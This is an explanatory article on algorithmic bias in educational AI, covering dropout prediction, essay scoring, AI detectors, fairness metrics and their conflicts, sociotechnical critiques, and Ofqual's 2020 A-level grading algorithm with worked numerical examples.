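# Algorithmic bias in educational AI and how students can be taught to contest it

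## Which school decisions AI takes part in, and what bias means there

Educational AI is software that learns from data and that schools and universities use to teach, assess, sort or monitor students. It includes programs that score essays, models that identify first-year students likely to drop out, and chatbots that help with algebra homework. Such a system is biased if it systematically treats groups of students differently in ways its purpose does not justify. A reading test should give weaker readers lower scores, but a test of spoken English is biased if it scores learners from one country below equally fluent learners from another. The lower score can keep someone out of university. Baker, Hawn and Lee, education researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, give this example in a review chapter for the OECD.

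### The decisions

Essay scoring software gives a piece of student writing a mark. An exam board may use that mark alongside a human one, while a class teacher may treat it as a provisional grade. Feedback tools return comments on the writing instead. These inform a smaller decision, what the student revises next, but that decision recurs with every draft.

A dropout early warning system uses grades, attendance and activity on the college's learning platform to estimate how likely each student is to fail or leave. It flags the students with the highest estimates, and an adviser decides whom to call. Course placement software uses similar records to predict how a student would do in a course such as first-year calculus, and the college uses the prediction to put the student in that course or in a remedial one. An unneeded remedial course can waste a semester, compared with a few minutes for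 an unneeded call from an adviser.

Schools use two other kinds of software to look for cheating. Exam proctoring software monitors a student through the webcam during a remote test and flags unusual moments, such as a second face in the picture, for staff to review. An AI detector estimates whether AI wrote a text. With either tool, the school then has to decide whether to accuse the student. NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025) describes a student named Ostovitz whose work was flagged by a teacher's detector. After a meeting, the teacher no longer believed that she had used AI. Ostovitz says she runs all her homework through several detectors before she hands it in. Her school district does not pay for the software and advises teachers not to rely on it.

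Tutoring systems choose a student's next exercise or, in newer versions built on chatbots, give explanations and questions in conversation. Each choice matters little by itself, but over a year they determine what a student has practised and how hard the material was.

How many teachers use AI depends on the task. In the National Education Union's February 2026 *State of education* survey of teachers in English state schools, 76% said they used AI tools for their work, up from 53% a year earlier, but only 7% used them for marking. American use may have levelled off. Langreo (2026) reported in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* that educators' use had held steady over the past year. Education Week (2025) put "grading tools" at 45% among teachers' uses of AI, citing a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. This is much higher than the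 English figure for marking, probably in part because of the wording of the questions, since "grading tools" could include software that marks multiple-choice quizzes. The Center's polling, as reported by NPR, also found that more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used an AI detector in the previous school year.

Figures for dropout prediction are scarcer and older. The nearest category in a survey by EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for technology in higher education, was "student success analytics", and 22% of respondents said their institution used AI for it.

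Many teachers who use these tools have received no guidance on them. Malek Ash and Senseman (2026), in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, surveyed 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026. They found that 58% had received no guidance, not even an informal conversation, on using AI for grading and feedback, and 69% had received none on using it for one-on-one tutoring.

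### How a model learns

To build an essay scorer, developers start with training data, the past examples from which a model learns, perhaps five thousand old essays. Each essay has a label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to reproduce. Here, the label is the mark a human gave. A simple version of the software turns each essay into a list of numbers (length, range of vocabulary, spelling errors) and gives each number a weight. It predicts a mark, compares it with the human mark, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the predictions come close to the labels, and the developers can run the model on essays that nobody has marked.

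The essay-scoring model has learned to reproduce human marks, which don't perfectly measure an essay's quality. If the original markers took points off for a regional dialect, the model's scores are closer to theirs when it takes points off too.

Baker and colleagues describe a harsher case, a model that predicts school violence. If staff write up fights involving Black students but ignore similar fights among other students, the labels used to train the model will be racially biased. Testing the model won't reliably reveal the problem, because the tester compares its predictions with the same faulty records. Baker and colleagues suggest that the best remedy may be to predict a different variable that is less affected by prejudice.

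Training data can also leave out some groups of students. A developer who collects records only from well-off suburban children has no reason to expect the model to work for poorer children in cities, even if the labels are accurate.

A proxy is a measured feature that stands in for something unmeasured, as a postcode may stand in for income. Proxies are often the only option. No college can measure motivation directly, for example, so many count logins instead. But proxies also make it hard to keep information about group membership out of a model. A developer can delete the column that records race, but where neighbourhoods are segregated, the postcode column still contains much of the same information. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to drop biased predictors of this sort.

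Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn differently. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) explains that developers train them on enormous collections of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. A teacher can ask one to grade an essay even though nobody has trained it on that school's marking, so there may be no set of graded essays to inspect for prejudice. Any associations in the training text between names or dialects and ability can still affect the grade.

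### From a score to a flag

A dropout model gives each student a score, say 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a student. The choice is often practical. For example, a college with enough advisers to call a quarter of its students will set the threshold so that about a quarter of them score above it.

Here is an invented college with 100 students, a year after the model has flagged 25 of them.

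| | Dropped out | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here 20 of 100 students, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of students without the outcome whom the system flags, here 10 of the 80 who stayed, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged students for whom the outcome occurs, here 15 of 25, or 60%.

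People often confuse the last two figures, which both count the same ten students who were flagged but stayed. "One in eight of the students who stayed got a flag" sounds tolerable and "four in ten flags were wrong" sounds much worse, but both describe this table.

The table also includes five students who dropped out without being flagged. The model caught 15 of the 20 who left, so its recall, the share of dropouts it flagged, was 75%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also produce more wrong flags. If the college flagged 40 students and caught 18 of the 20, recall would rise to 90%, but 22 of the flags would be wrong and precision would fall to 45%. Which threshold is better depends on what happens after a student is flagged. Baker and colleagues point out that when recall is poorer for one group, students in it who need help go without, whereas poorer precision means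 help for students who didn't need it, which at best wastes their time. A false accusation of cheating does more damage than unneeded help.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of students who drop out. If the same model, still with 75% recall and a 12.5% false positive rate, were used at a college where only 40 of 800 students drop out, it would correctly flag 30 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the 760 who stay. Its precision would fall from 60% to 24%. The same problem affects any search for something rare, such as cheating in a class where nearly everyone is honest.

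### Three things that people call bias

Researchers disagree about what "bias" means. Baker and colleagues cite a survey of 146 papers which found that authors were often unclear about how a system was biased or what harm would follow. Some researchers count any harmful property of the data or the process as bias. Others, including Baker and colleagues, limit the term to cases where a model performs substantially better for one group than for another, partly because most published research in education has measured this. Distinguishing between unequal error, unequal treatment of identical work and unequal outcomes clears up much of the confusion, since a system can have any one of them without the other two.

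Unequal error means that the system is wrong more often, or wrong in a different direction, for one group. Suppose the table above describes 100 students who live on campus, and the model uses only missed classes as input. Among 100 commuting students, 20 also drop out and the model also flags 25, but only five of those flags are right, because many commuters miss classes for their jobs and stay enrolled. Precision is then 60% for residents and 20% for commuters, even though both groups receive the same number of flags and any two students with the same attendance get the same score.

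Unequal treatment of identical work means that the same essay or record gets a different result when only the student's identity changes. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which language models gave more confident or positive assessments when a prompt contained a male-associated name than when an equivalent prompt contained a female one. Such a difference may not show up in averages. For example, a scorer might add one mark to argumentative essays by boys and take one off those by girls, then do the reverse with stories. The same argumentative essay would get two marks more under a boy's name than under a girl's. But if boys and girls write equally well, and half of each group's pieces are stories, both groups would get the same average mark. Their scoring errors would also be the same size, because every piece is off by exactly one mark.

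Unequal outcome means that groups end up with different shares of the flags, grades or places. Suppose 20 of 100 residents and 40 of 100 commuters are about to drop out, and a model predicts this perfectly. It flags those 60 students and nobody else, and it gives identical records identical scores, but commuters still get twice as many flags. If each flagged student gets a tutor, the system seems to be serving its purpose, but if the college uses the flags to keep students out of a demanding course, it harms commuters more than residents. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that is neutral on its face harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

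For all three comparisons, someone has to choose the groups. Most studies in education compare a few racial and ethnic groups, or men and women, and most come from the United States. Baker and colleagues attribute this partly to what data researchers can easily get. They mention other groups that a system might serve badly, including rural students, children of military families and slower learners, but few people have checked whether this happens.

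### Where the bias comes from, and what students might do about it

There are three main views about where bias comes from. The first holds that bias is a measurable fault in the model, which developers can find by comparing its performance across groups and can reduce with better data or a corrected algorithm. Supporters of this view have developed formal fairness criteria for this purpose. The second, sociotechnical view locates bias in the combination of software, people, rules and institutions. For example, a model that helps teachers notice bored students may do that well but become unfair once a school uses it to grade participation. The third view traces bias to an unequal society and holds that software trained on that society's records will pass the inequality on, even when it works as its makers intended.

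People can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about where the bias lies. With the school violence model, one person sees a corrupted label, another sees a school whose staff both write the reports and act on the predictions, and a third sees racial prejudice in school discipline that predates the software. Each would spend money on fixing a different problem.

They would also teach students different things. AI literacy is the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and evaluate AI. Critical AI literacy also asks who builds a system, whose data it uses, who is harmed and how people can change it. *Move beyond technical skills and embed AI literacy* (Times Higher Education, 2026) argues that universities should teach the wider version because using AI effectively and responsibly is essential but not enough. *Young people are being judged by algorithms* (Karim, 2026)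 argues that schools should teach all pupils how software reaches decisions about them, where those decisions go wrong and how to respond.

Contesting an automated system or its decision means questioning it, appealing against it, trying to change it or refusing it. A student can contest one decision by asking a teacher to look again at a detector's result, while a student council can contest the system by asking the school to stop using detectors. The council will need evidence about more than one student's essay.

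## The view that bias is a measurable fault in the model

Many researchers who build predictive models for schools treat bias as a technical fault that enters at identifiable steps and that developers can correct. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, describe a progression in which someone studies a bias that nobody had noticed, the bias becomes known, and developers can start to fix it. They argue that much of the bias in a model's predictions comes from the data that went into it or from what schools do with the results, rather than from the algorithm itself.

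Baker and colleagues consider it fairly simple to check a model for bias once a developer knows which group each student belongs to.

### Where bias gets in

Developers first choose what the model will predict. A tutoring company might ask students how well they understood a lesson and train a model to predict their answers. Baker and Hawn warn that such answers can vary with confidence, culture or stereotype threat (the pressure people feel when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group). If girls in a physics course understand as much as boys but rate their understanding lower, the model will learn to underestimate girls. Dropout is also a questionable target. Colleges use dropout predictions to decide whom to help, but McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, point out that the likelihood of dropping out is not a reliable proxy for needing help.

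Developers need a sample that includes enough students from each group. One university's graduation model drew on data from more than 14,000 students, but only 44 were Indigenous, and the model's performance for them was very unstable. Baker and Hawn suggest pooling records from several universities in such cases, because even one university's complete records may include too few students from a small group.

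People often supply the labels, and they can misjudge students from other backgrounds. American coders made systematic errors when they labelled the emotions of Turkish students from their facial expressions. Baker and Hawn recommend that members of the students' own group do the labelling where possible.

The choice of features, the facts about each student that the model uses, can also introduce bias. A model might become more accurate by predicting grades five points lower for everyone in some group, which penalizes new students for past inequality. Baker and Hawn cite a survey of educational data mining which found that about half of the papers with demographic data used some of it to make predictions without using it to test the model. They also describe models of undergraduate grades that wrongly predicted worse results for first-generation and poorer students when the developers included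 personal background. The models became fairer when the developers used only survey answers and records of online activity. Leaving demographics out need not reduce accuracy, judging by a Wisconsin early warning system that McConvey and colleagues mention.

At the fitting stage, developers choose between one model for everybody and separate models for different groups. Software that detected students' emotions worked better for urban, suburban and rural students when developers trained a detector for each group than when they trained one on all three together. But in a study of automated scoring for test-takers from six countries, training one model per country increased the bias.

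Finally, a school uses the model, sometimes on students unlike those in the training data. Baker and Hawn describe a model of exam achievement, trained on American students, that was highly accurate in other rich countries but less so in poorer ones. A school can also use a model for a new purpose, as when it uses the boredom detector to grade participation.

### Which students researchers have checked

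Baker and Hawn found several studies of nationality in addition to the usual comparisons by race and gender. In a later OECD chapter, Baker and colleagues counted 16 American studies of race and 12 of gender. Models were typically less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, while the gender studies differed on whether models were less accurate for male or female students. More recent studies of race often found smaller effects. Baker and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have left small effects unpublished, or that newer studies cover a wider range of settings.

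Researchers have studied other groups far less. Baker and Hawn found two studies of disability, two of urban and rural students, one of students with a family member in the military, and only one that included Indigenous students. They knew of none on transgender or non-binary students, religious minorities or the children of migrant workers.

The usual categories are also coarse. Researchers group Japanese-American and Cambodian-American students together as Asian-American, and they rarely look at combinations such as Black girls. A model might serve Black girls badly even if it works well enough for Black students overall and for girls overall.

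### Measuring the difference

Two common criteria use the rates from the invented college in the previous section. The first, equal false positive rates, is met when the system wrongly flags the same share of each group's students who would have stayed. The second, equal precision, is met when the same share of each group's flagged students drop out.

Both figures depend on the threshold. At the invented college, the system caught 75% of the dropouts at the first threshold and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the students who stayed. At the lower threshold, it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 27.5% (22 of 80). Each threshold gives one point on a graph, with the false positive rate along the bottom and recall up the side. Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the system flags nobody to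 the corner where it flags everybody.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks students. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen dropout a higher score than a randomly chosen student who stayed. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, is the area between a model's ROC curves for two groups, so identical curves give zero. Subtracting one group's AUC from the other's can miss a difference. If a model works better for men at strict thresholds and better for women at loose ones, the curves cross and the two gaps cancel out in the subtraction, but ABROCA adds them together.

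ABROCA is never negative, so random variation alone can make an unbiased model look biased. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated pairs of groups for which a model worked equally well. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, and 0.03 even with 1,000. Many of the minority groups in education research number only in the hundreds, so some published findings of bias may be noise. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) proposes a significance test to address this.

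In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited four designs of knowledge tracing model, which tutoring systems use to predict whether a student will get the next question right. They used almost 16 million answers from the maths platform Eedi, and shuffled students' group labels 200 times to see how large an ABROCA chance alone would produce. All four designs predicted less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or similar support, with an ABROCA of 0.018 to 0.023. Dang and colleagues call these differences small in absolute terms and don't claim that they harm students directly. But these figures are averages, and the gaps on individual maths skills could be larger. In the most accurate design, ABROCA reached 0.122 on the worst of 195 skills.

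In their second dataset, from the Open University in Britain, the measured bias depended on which marks counted as correct. When Dang and colleagues set the cut-off at 70, the models predicted women's results less accurately than men's. The difference was not statistically significant at 60, but it was significant again at 40, the official pass mark. An auditor who tried only one cut-off could have reached a different conclusion from the same students' work.

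### Why two reasonable criteria conflict

When two groups drop out at different rates, a system that catches the same share of dropouts in each group generally can't have both equal false positive rates and equal precision, though both sound like things a fair system should have.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Take a group of N students with base rate p, so that pN of them drop out. The false negative rate, or FNR, is the share of those dropouts that the system misses, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If precision is 60%, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones. More generally, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags multiplied by (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N students who stayed gives the false positive rate, or FPR. N cancels, which leaves:

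FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If precision and the FNR are the same in both groups, the last two terms are the same too. The first term still differs, because it depends only on the base rate.

Here is an invented case with two groups of 1,000 students.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop out | 400 | 100 |
| Stay | 600 | 900 |
| Dropouts correctly flagged | 240 | 60 |
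| Stayers wrongly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Share of dropouts caught | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 4.4% |

Six in ten flags are correct in each group. But among students who will stay, those in group A are six times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The college could lower the threshold for group B until its false positive rate also reached 26.7%. That would produce 240 wrong flags, and precision for group B would fall to 29% even if the system caught all 100 of the group's dropouts. The college could instead raise the threshold for group A until the false positive rate fell to 4.4%, which allows about 27 wrong flags. To keep precision at 60%, the system could then make only 40 correct flags, and it would catch 10% of group A's dropouts compared with 60% of group B's. The conflict goes away if the base rates are equal or the system never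 flags anyone wrongly, but colleges can't count on either.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The software's maker replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally precise for both groups. Both were right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with that difference, equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

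Chouldechova also showed that unequal error rates can produce disparate impact when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. The same reasoning applies to a flag that keeps students out of a course.

### Reducing the difference

Reweighting changes how much each past student counts in training. In the invented case, a quarter of the 2,000 students drop out, so if dropping out were unrelated to group, each group would have 250 dropouts. Group A has 400, so the developer counts each of them as 250/400, or 0.625, of a student. Group B has 100, so each counts as 2.5. The students who stay get weights of 1.25 in group A and 0.83 in group B. The model then learns from data in which both groups appear to drop out at the same rate of 25%, so it is less likely to use group membership, or a proxy for it, to predict dropout.

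Adversarial training adds a second model, which learns to identify a student's group from the first model's internal calculations. The developer trains the first model to predict the outcome well while making the group as hard as possible for the second model to identify. If this works, those calculations contain little information about the student's group.

Group-specific thresholds change the score at which a student is flagged, without changing the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an artificial example with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, and the two groups' false negative rates are also close, at 28.2% and 26.6%. But the formula above implies that precision in the second group falls to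 about 54%, against 73% in the first. A student who scores 0.40 is also now flagged in the second group but not in the first, even though in this example the same score means the same risk in both.

These methods have a mixed record in education. Baker and colleagues describe a Chilean university's model for predicting first-year dropout, which worked less well for women and for students from private high schools. Researchers applied several fairness techniques and made both the predictions and the resulting offers of support more equal. Baker and Hawn also report a correction to a model of course grades that improved several measures of fairness.

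More recent tests have had worse results. Dang and colleagues tried reweighting and adversarial training on all four of their designs, and ABROCA changed by no more than 0.0015 wherever the model stayed accurate. In the one case where it did not, adversarial training cut ABROCA from 0.019 to 0.004 but also cut the model's AUC from 0.839 to 0.711, and the apparent gain in fairness could have been due to chance. Delikoura and colleagues describe research by Rzepka on more than 52,000 learners, in which adding copies of minority students' records or building separate models failed to reduce bias and could make it worse for some groups.

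McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting a model's outputs after training, using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college. The adjustments shifted errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. The study covered only one college and a research model, but its result matters to colleges that buy software, because they often can't change anything except the outputs.

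Reviews generally suggest that making a model fairer will make it somewhat less accurate. Chinta, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FairAIED*, list balancing fairness and accuracy among the long-standing problems of educational AI. Outside education, *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) cites work by Hort and colleagues in which methods for reducing bias were ineffective in a significant number of cases and often involved a trade-off with accuracy. Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, in *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, write that practitioners often resist fairness constraints because they fear losing accuracy.

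Dang and colleagues found an example of the trade-off. Their most accurate design, which accounted for the difficulty of each question, also had the largest gap between richer and poorer students. Removing that component lowered the model's AUC on the Eedi data from 0.807 to 0.766 and its ABROCA from 0.023 to 0.018.

Still, a model's measured accuracy can fall when its real accuracy has not. If prejudiced staff produced the labels, a fairer model will disagree with those labels more often and so look less accurate. Collecting more records from a badly served group can also improve predictions for that group without making anyone else's worse. This is one reason to prefer better data collection, Baker and Hawn's main recommendation, to correcting a finished model.

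### Whether schools should collect the data

Better data includes students' demographics, because without them nobody can compare a model's errors across groups. Baker and Hawn argue that well-meant privacy rules can therefore prevent people from finding bias. Ethics boards often treat demographic data as higher-risk and make it harder to collect. Baker and colleagues give an American example in which a researcher who records students' demographics must get their parents' consent, while one who leaves them out needs no consent. This makes it easier for researchers to omit demographics and never look for bias.

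Limits on how long a company may keep records can have the same effect. A company that must delete its data after a year can't find out whether its predictions about graduation were right.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to check their products for bias, since evidence of it invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits. Baker and colleagues therefore want governments to require these checks. They suggest that any educational algorithm with more than perhaps 1,000 active users should come with published evidence of how well it works for different groups. In return, companies that follow the required security practices would get some protection from liability.

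There are good reasons for the privacy rules too. Most of the students are children, and records of disability, family income or national origin could do lasting harm if they leaked. Removing names may not be enough. Baker and Hawn themselves give the example of a class with only one Indigenous girl, whom anyone at the school could identify from her demographic details. Trained models can also leak information, and *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can use a model's outputs to work out whether a particular student's record was in its training data.

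As a compromise, Baker and Hawn suggest letting researchers run analyses on demographic data without seeing it, and making them sign agreements not to re-identify students. Yu and colleagues describe another option that needs no demographic data. Their method infers which students a model may be treating unfairly and retrains the model to serve them better. This may help those students, but the school still can't tell whether its Indigenous students, for example, are among them. The dispute is hardest to settle for small groups, whose members are the easiest to identify and whose results are the most uncertain. Demographic data can be scarce even in a very large dataset, as Dang and colleagues found with the Eedi data, where 71% of students had no record of whether they qualified for free school meals.

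### Who chooses the criterion

Even with perfect data, deciding which criterion matters is a value judgement. The formula shows that the college with groups A and B can't meet every criterion, but it doesn't determine which one the college should give up. Chouldechova says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Baker and Hawn point out that researchers on standardised tests had reached the same impasse by the mid-1970s. Their formal definitions of fairness conflicted, they struggled to find a principled way to choose between them, and some worried that the whole effort distracted from inequality itself.

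Ben Green and colleagues, whose work Baker and Hawn discuss, make a similar objection to today's measures, arguing that a number that looks objective can let developers avoid asking what else may go wrong when a school relies on an algorithm for important decisions. Other critics use the term "abstraction trap" for improving a model's technical properties without considering the setting in which people use it.

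Baker and Hawn accept much of this but still want more measurement. They recommend reporting several measures together to make the trade-offs and assumptions behind each option explicit. A college's choice of measures matters. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for a dashboard on which the fairness scores of different groups converge while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

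A college that reports only its 60% precision has still chosen, knowingly or not, to wrongly flag 26.7% of the students who stay in group A and 4.4% of those in group B. If it publishes all three figures, a student in group A can ask why the college considers those error rates acceptable.

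## The view that bias comes from the whole system of people, rules and software

In the sociotechnical view, bias can come from the decisions people make around software as well as from the software itself. A college's dropout software, for example, only flags students. Advisers decide whom to call first, managers decide how many advisers to employ, and someone decided that the college should predict dropout at all. The college can therefore publish every error rate of the software and still treat students unfairly.

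Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) give an influential version of this view in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They work on algorithmic fairness themselves, and they object to abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Abstraction makes code reusable, but they argue that fairness is a property of whole systems, such as courts or workplaces, in which the software is only one part, so calling the software itself fair is a category error.

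### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues name five traps that designers fall into when they ignore the social setting where their software is used. Most of their examples come from criminal courts and hiring, but similar cases arise in schools.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is meant to be fair. American judges often see a defendant's risk score, but they don't always follow it. A designer might guarantee that the scores keep racial disparities below some limit, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the judges' decisions if they override the scores more often for one group. Suppose a college's software correctly flags 50 residents and 50 commuters who are about to drop out. Advisers phone during office hours and reach 45 of the residents but only 15 of the commuters, because the others are at work. An audit of the software would find no difference between the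 groups, yet 90% of the residents get help and only 30% of the commuters do.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool in a setting it doesn't fit. Selbst and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French-designed generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity. Tutoring software can fail similarly. Many programs are designed for one student per screen and estimate what that student knows from the answers. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, cite research showing that students in some cultures tend to work through these programs together. If three friends share a screen, the software may credit one of them with what the other two know, and move on too soon.

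The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues point out that fairness depends partly on procedure, which criteria such as equal precision leave out. For example, firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, even though she loses her job either way. Suppose two schools use the same AI detector, with the same false positive rate for every group. One lets an accused student show her drafts before anyone decides, and the other punishes her immediately. Only the first school treats the student fairly, even though the detector's error rates are the same in both.

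New software also changes how people behave, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. As a small example, Ostovitz now checks her own homework with AI detectors. Software can change what an institution values, too. Selbst and colleagues worry that risk scores will make judges think more about dangerousness and less about rehabilitation, because only dangerousness is scored. A college that scores students' risk of dropping out might start to judge its advisers by how many students stay, even when some students would be better off transferring.

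The solutionism trap is to assume that the best remedy must involve technology. A rural school might have a model that predicts very accurately which students will miss the first lesson, all of whom take a bus that arrives ten minutes after it starts. Adding bus data could make the model even more accurate, but the school needs a different timetable. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider the traps in reverse order and begin by asking whether to build anything. They also want designers to compare a proposed system with the existing human process and with policies that would make the system unnecessary.

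### From the design meeting to the classroom

Holstein and Doroudi apply similar thinking to education and follow the software from its first design to its use in class. Inequality can enter before there is a model, because companies test early versions with teachers and students who are willing to take part, and these tend to be relatively privileged. By the time other schools adopt the product, the developers have fitted it to the needs of those early testers. Details of the design matter too. In an experiment by Finkelstein and colleagues, African American students showed more scientific reasoning when an on-screen character spoke African American Vernacular English than when it spoke mainstream American English.

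An algorithm can widen gaps between students even if nobody's prejudice has affected the data. Many tutoring programs give a student practice on a skill until a model estimates that the student has mastered it. Doroudi and Brunskill found that when developers fit one model to everybody, slower learners are more likely to get too little practice. In a simplified example, quick learners need four exercises, slow learners need eight, and a model fitted to both predicts that six will be enough. The quick learners then do two more exercises than they need, and the slow learners do two too few. Fitting a separate model to each group doesn't always solve this, because slower learners can still get too little practice if the model's basic assumptions about how people learn are wrong.

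Teachers then have to interpret what the software shows them. Two dashboards can run on the same model, but one might draw a teacher's attention to students who are doing better than she expected, while the other mostly confirms what she already believed. If her beliefs are wrong, the second could make bias worse, however accurate the model is.

The way people use a model can also distort the data it learns from later. Holstein and Doroudi describe Lum and Isaac's simulation of predictive policing software. The software sent officers to certain areas, the officers recorded more crime there because they were looking there, and the new records led the software to send even more officers. A school that watches flagged students more closely could create the same loop, since staff will notice more of their misbehaviour.

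Holstein and Doroudi think that software can also narrow gaps. On free online courses, short exercises about belonging and personal values raised completion rates among students in less developed countries, and may have closed the gap with students in richer ones. They also suggest that software could point out where its estimate of a student differs from the teacher's, so that the teacher reconsiders. Because the software's estimate may be the wrong one, they want it to show its uncertainty and avoid confident instructions.

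Some of Holstein and Doroudi's proposals have drawbacks. Tutoring software often helps the students who already know the most, because it lets them move ahead faster. A program could instead keep the class on roughly the same chapter and give quick students deeper work. Critics object that schools shouldn't hold anyone back just to close a gap. Holstein and Doroudi accept there may be a trade-off and ask developers to make it deliberately rather than by default.

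Holstein and Doroudi only partly answer the worry that governments will use software as an excuse to cut teaching jobs. For example, a tutoring program can teach children during a long teachers' strike, but a government might then decide that it needs fewer teachers. Holstein and Doroudi say that researchers and policymakers share a responsibility to prevent this, but they don't explain how researchers could stop a government that wants to save money.

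### How England graded its students in 2020

A levels are the exams that English students usually take at 18, and universities use the grades (A* down to E, or U for a fail) to choose applicants. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. It still wanted students to get grades, with a national spread much like other years'. The exam regulator, Ofqual, designed an algorithm to do this and describes it in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The algorithm was simpler than most educational AI, but it also applied patterns from past data to new students.

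For each subject, teachers estimated the grade that each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. The estimated grades were generous. According to the report's executive summary, using them would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students with cautious teachers would have lost out.

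Ofqual therefore had the exam boards calculate the grades. For each school and subject, they started with the grades of the previous three years' students. They then adjusted for prior attainment, which for A levels meant results in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16. National data showed how students with given GCSE results usually did at A level. If this year's students had better GCSEs than their predecessors, the school's predicted grades went up. For the share of students at a given grade or higher, the calculation was:

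P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the school's past share, p is the share that national patterns would predict for those past students, and q is the same prediction for this year's students. The adjustment is scaled by r, the proportion of students with usable GCSE records (the lower of the past and current figures). In Ofqual's own example, 6.7% of a school's past students had got an A*. National patterns predicted 5.2% for those students and 6.5% for the new ones, and r was 0.89, so the school's predicted share rose to 7.9%, which came to three of its 35 students.

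The boards then went down the teachers' ranking and assigned the predicted grades in order. At this school the top three students got an A*, the next five got an A, and so on. Finally, the boards adjusted the cut-offs between grades across the country to bring results into line with a national prediction. This could change the grade of a student close to a boundary. In a large class, the calculation used the teachers' ranking but not the grades they had submitted.

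### A class of 25

A hypothetical school has entered 25 students for A level biology every year, and none of its last 75 students got an A*. This year's class has the same GCSE results as earlier classes, so the past grades need no adjustment.

| Grade | Past three years | Teachers' grades this year | Calculated grades this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 21 | 8 | 7 |
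| C | 27 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 25 |

The best student in the class gets an A, however good she is, because the school's predicted share of A*s is zero. Her teachers can rank her first, but they can't report how far ahead of the others she is.

Excellent GCSEs might not have got her an A* either. Suppose she is in the top tenth of the country and replaces a student in the fifth tenth, while the rest of the class is unchanged. In the national data that Ofqual uses for its example, 36.1% of students in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. She therefore adds 0.356 of an expected A* to a class of 25, which raises the school's predicted share from zero to 1.4%. The calculation awards a class of this size one A* only if the share is at least 2%, which is half a student and rounds up to one. She still gets an A, unless the final national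 adjustment lifts her over the boundary. Ofqual stresses that a student's own GCSE results did not dictate her grade. They only helped to predict the group's results.

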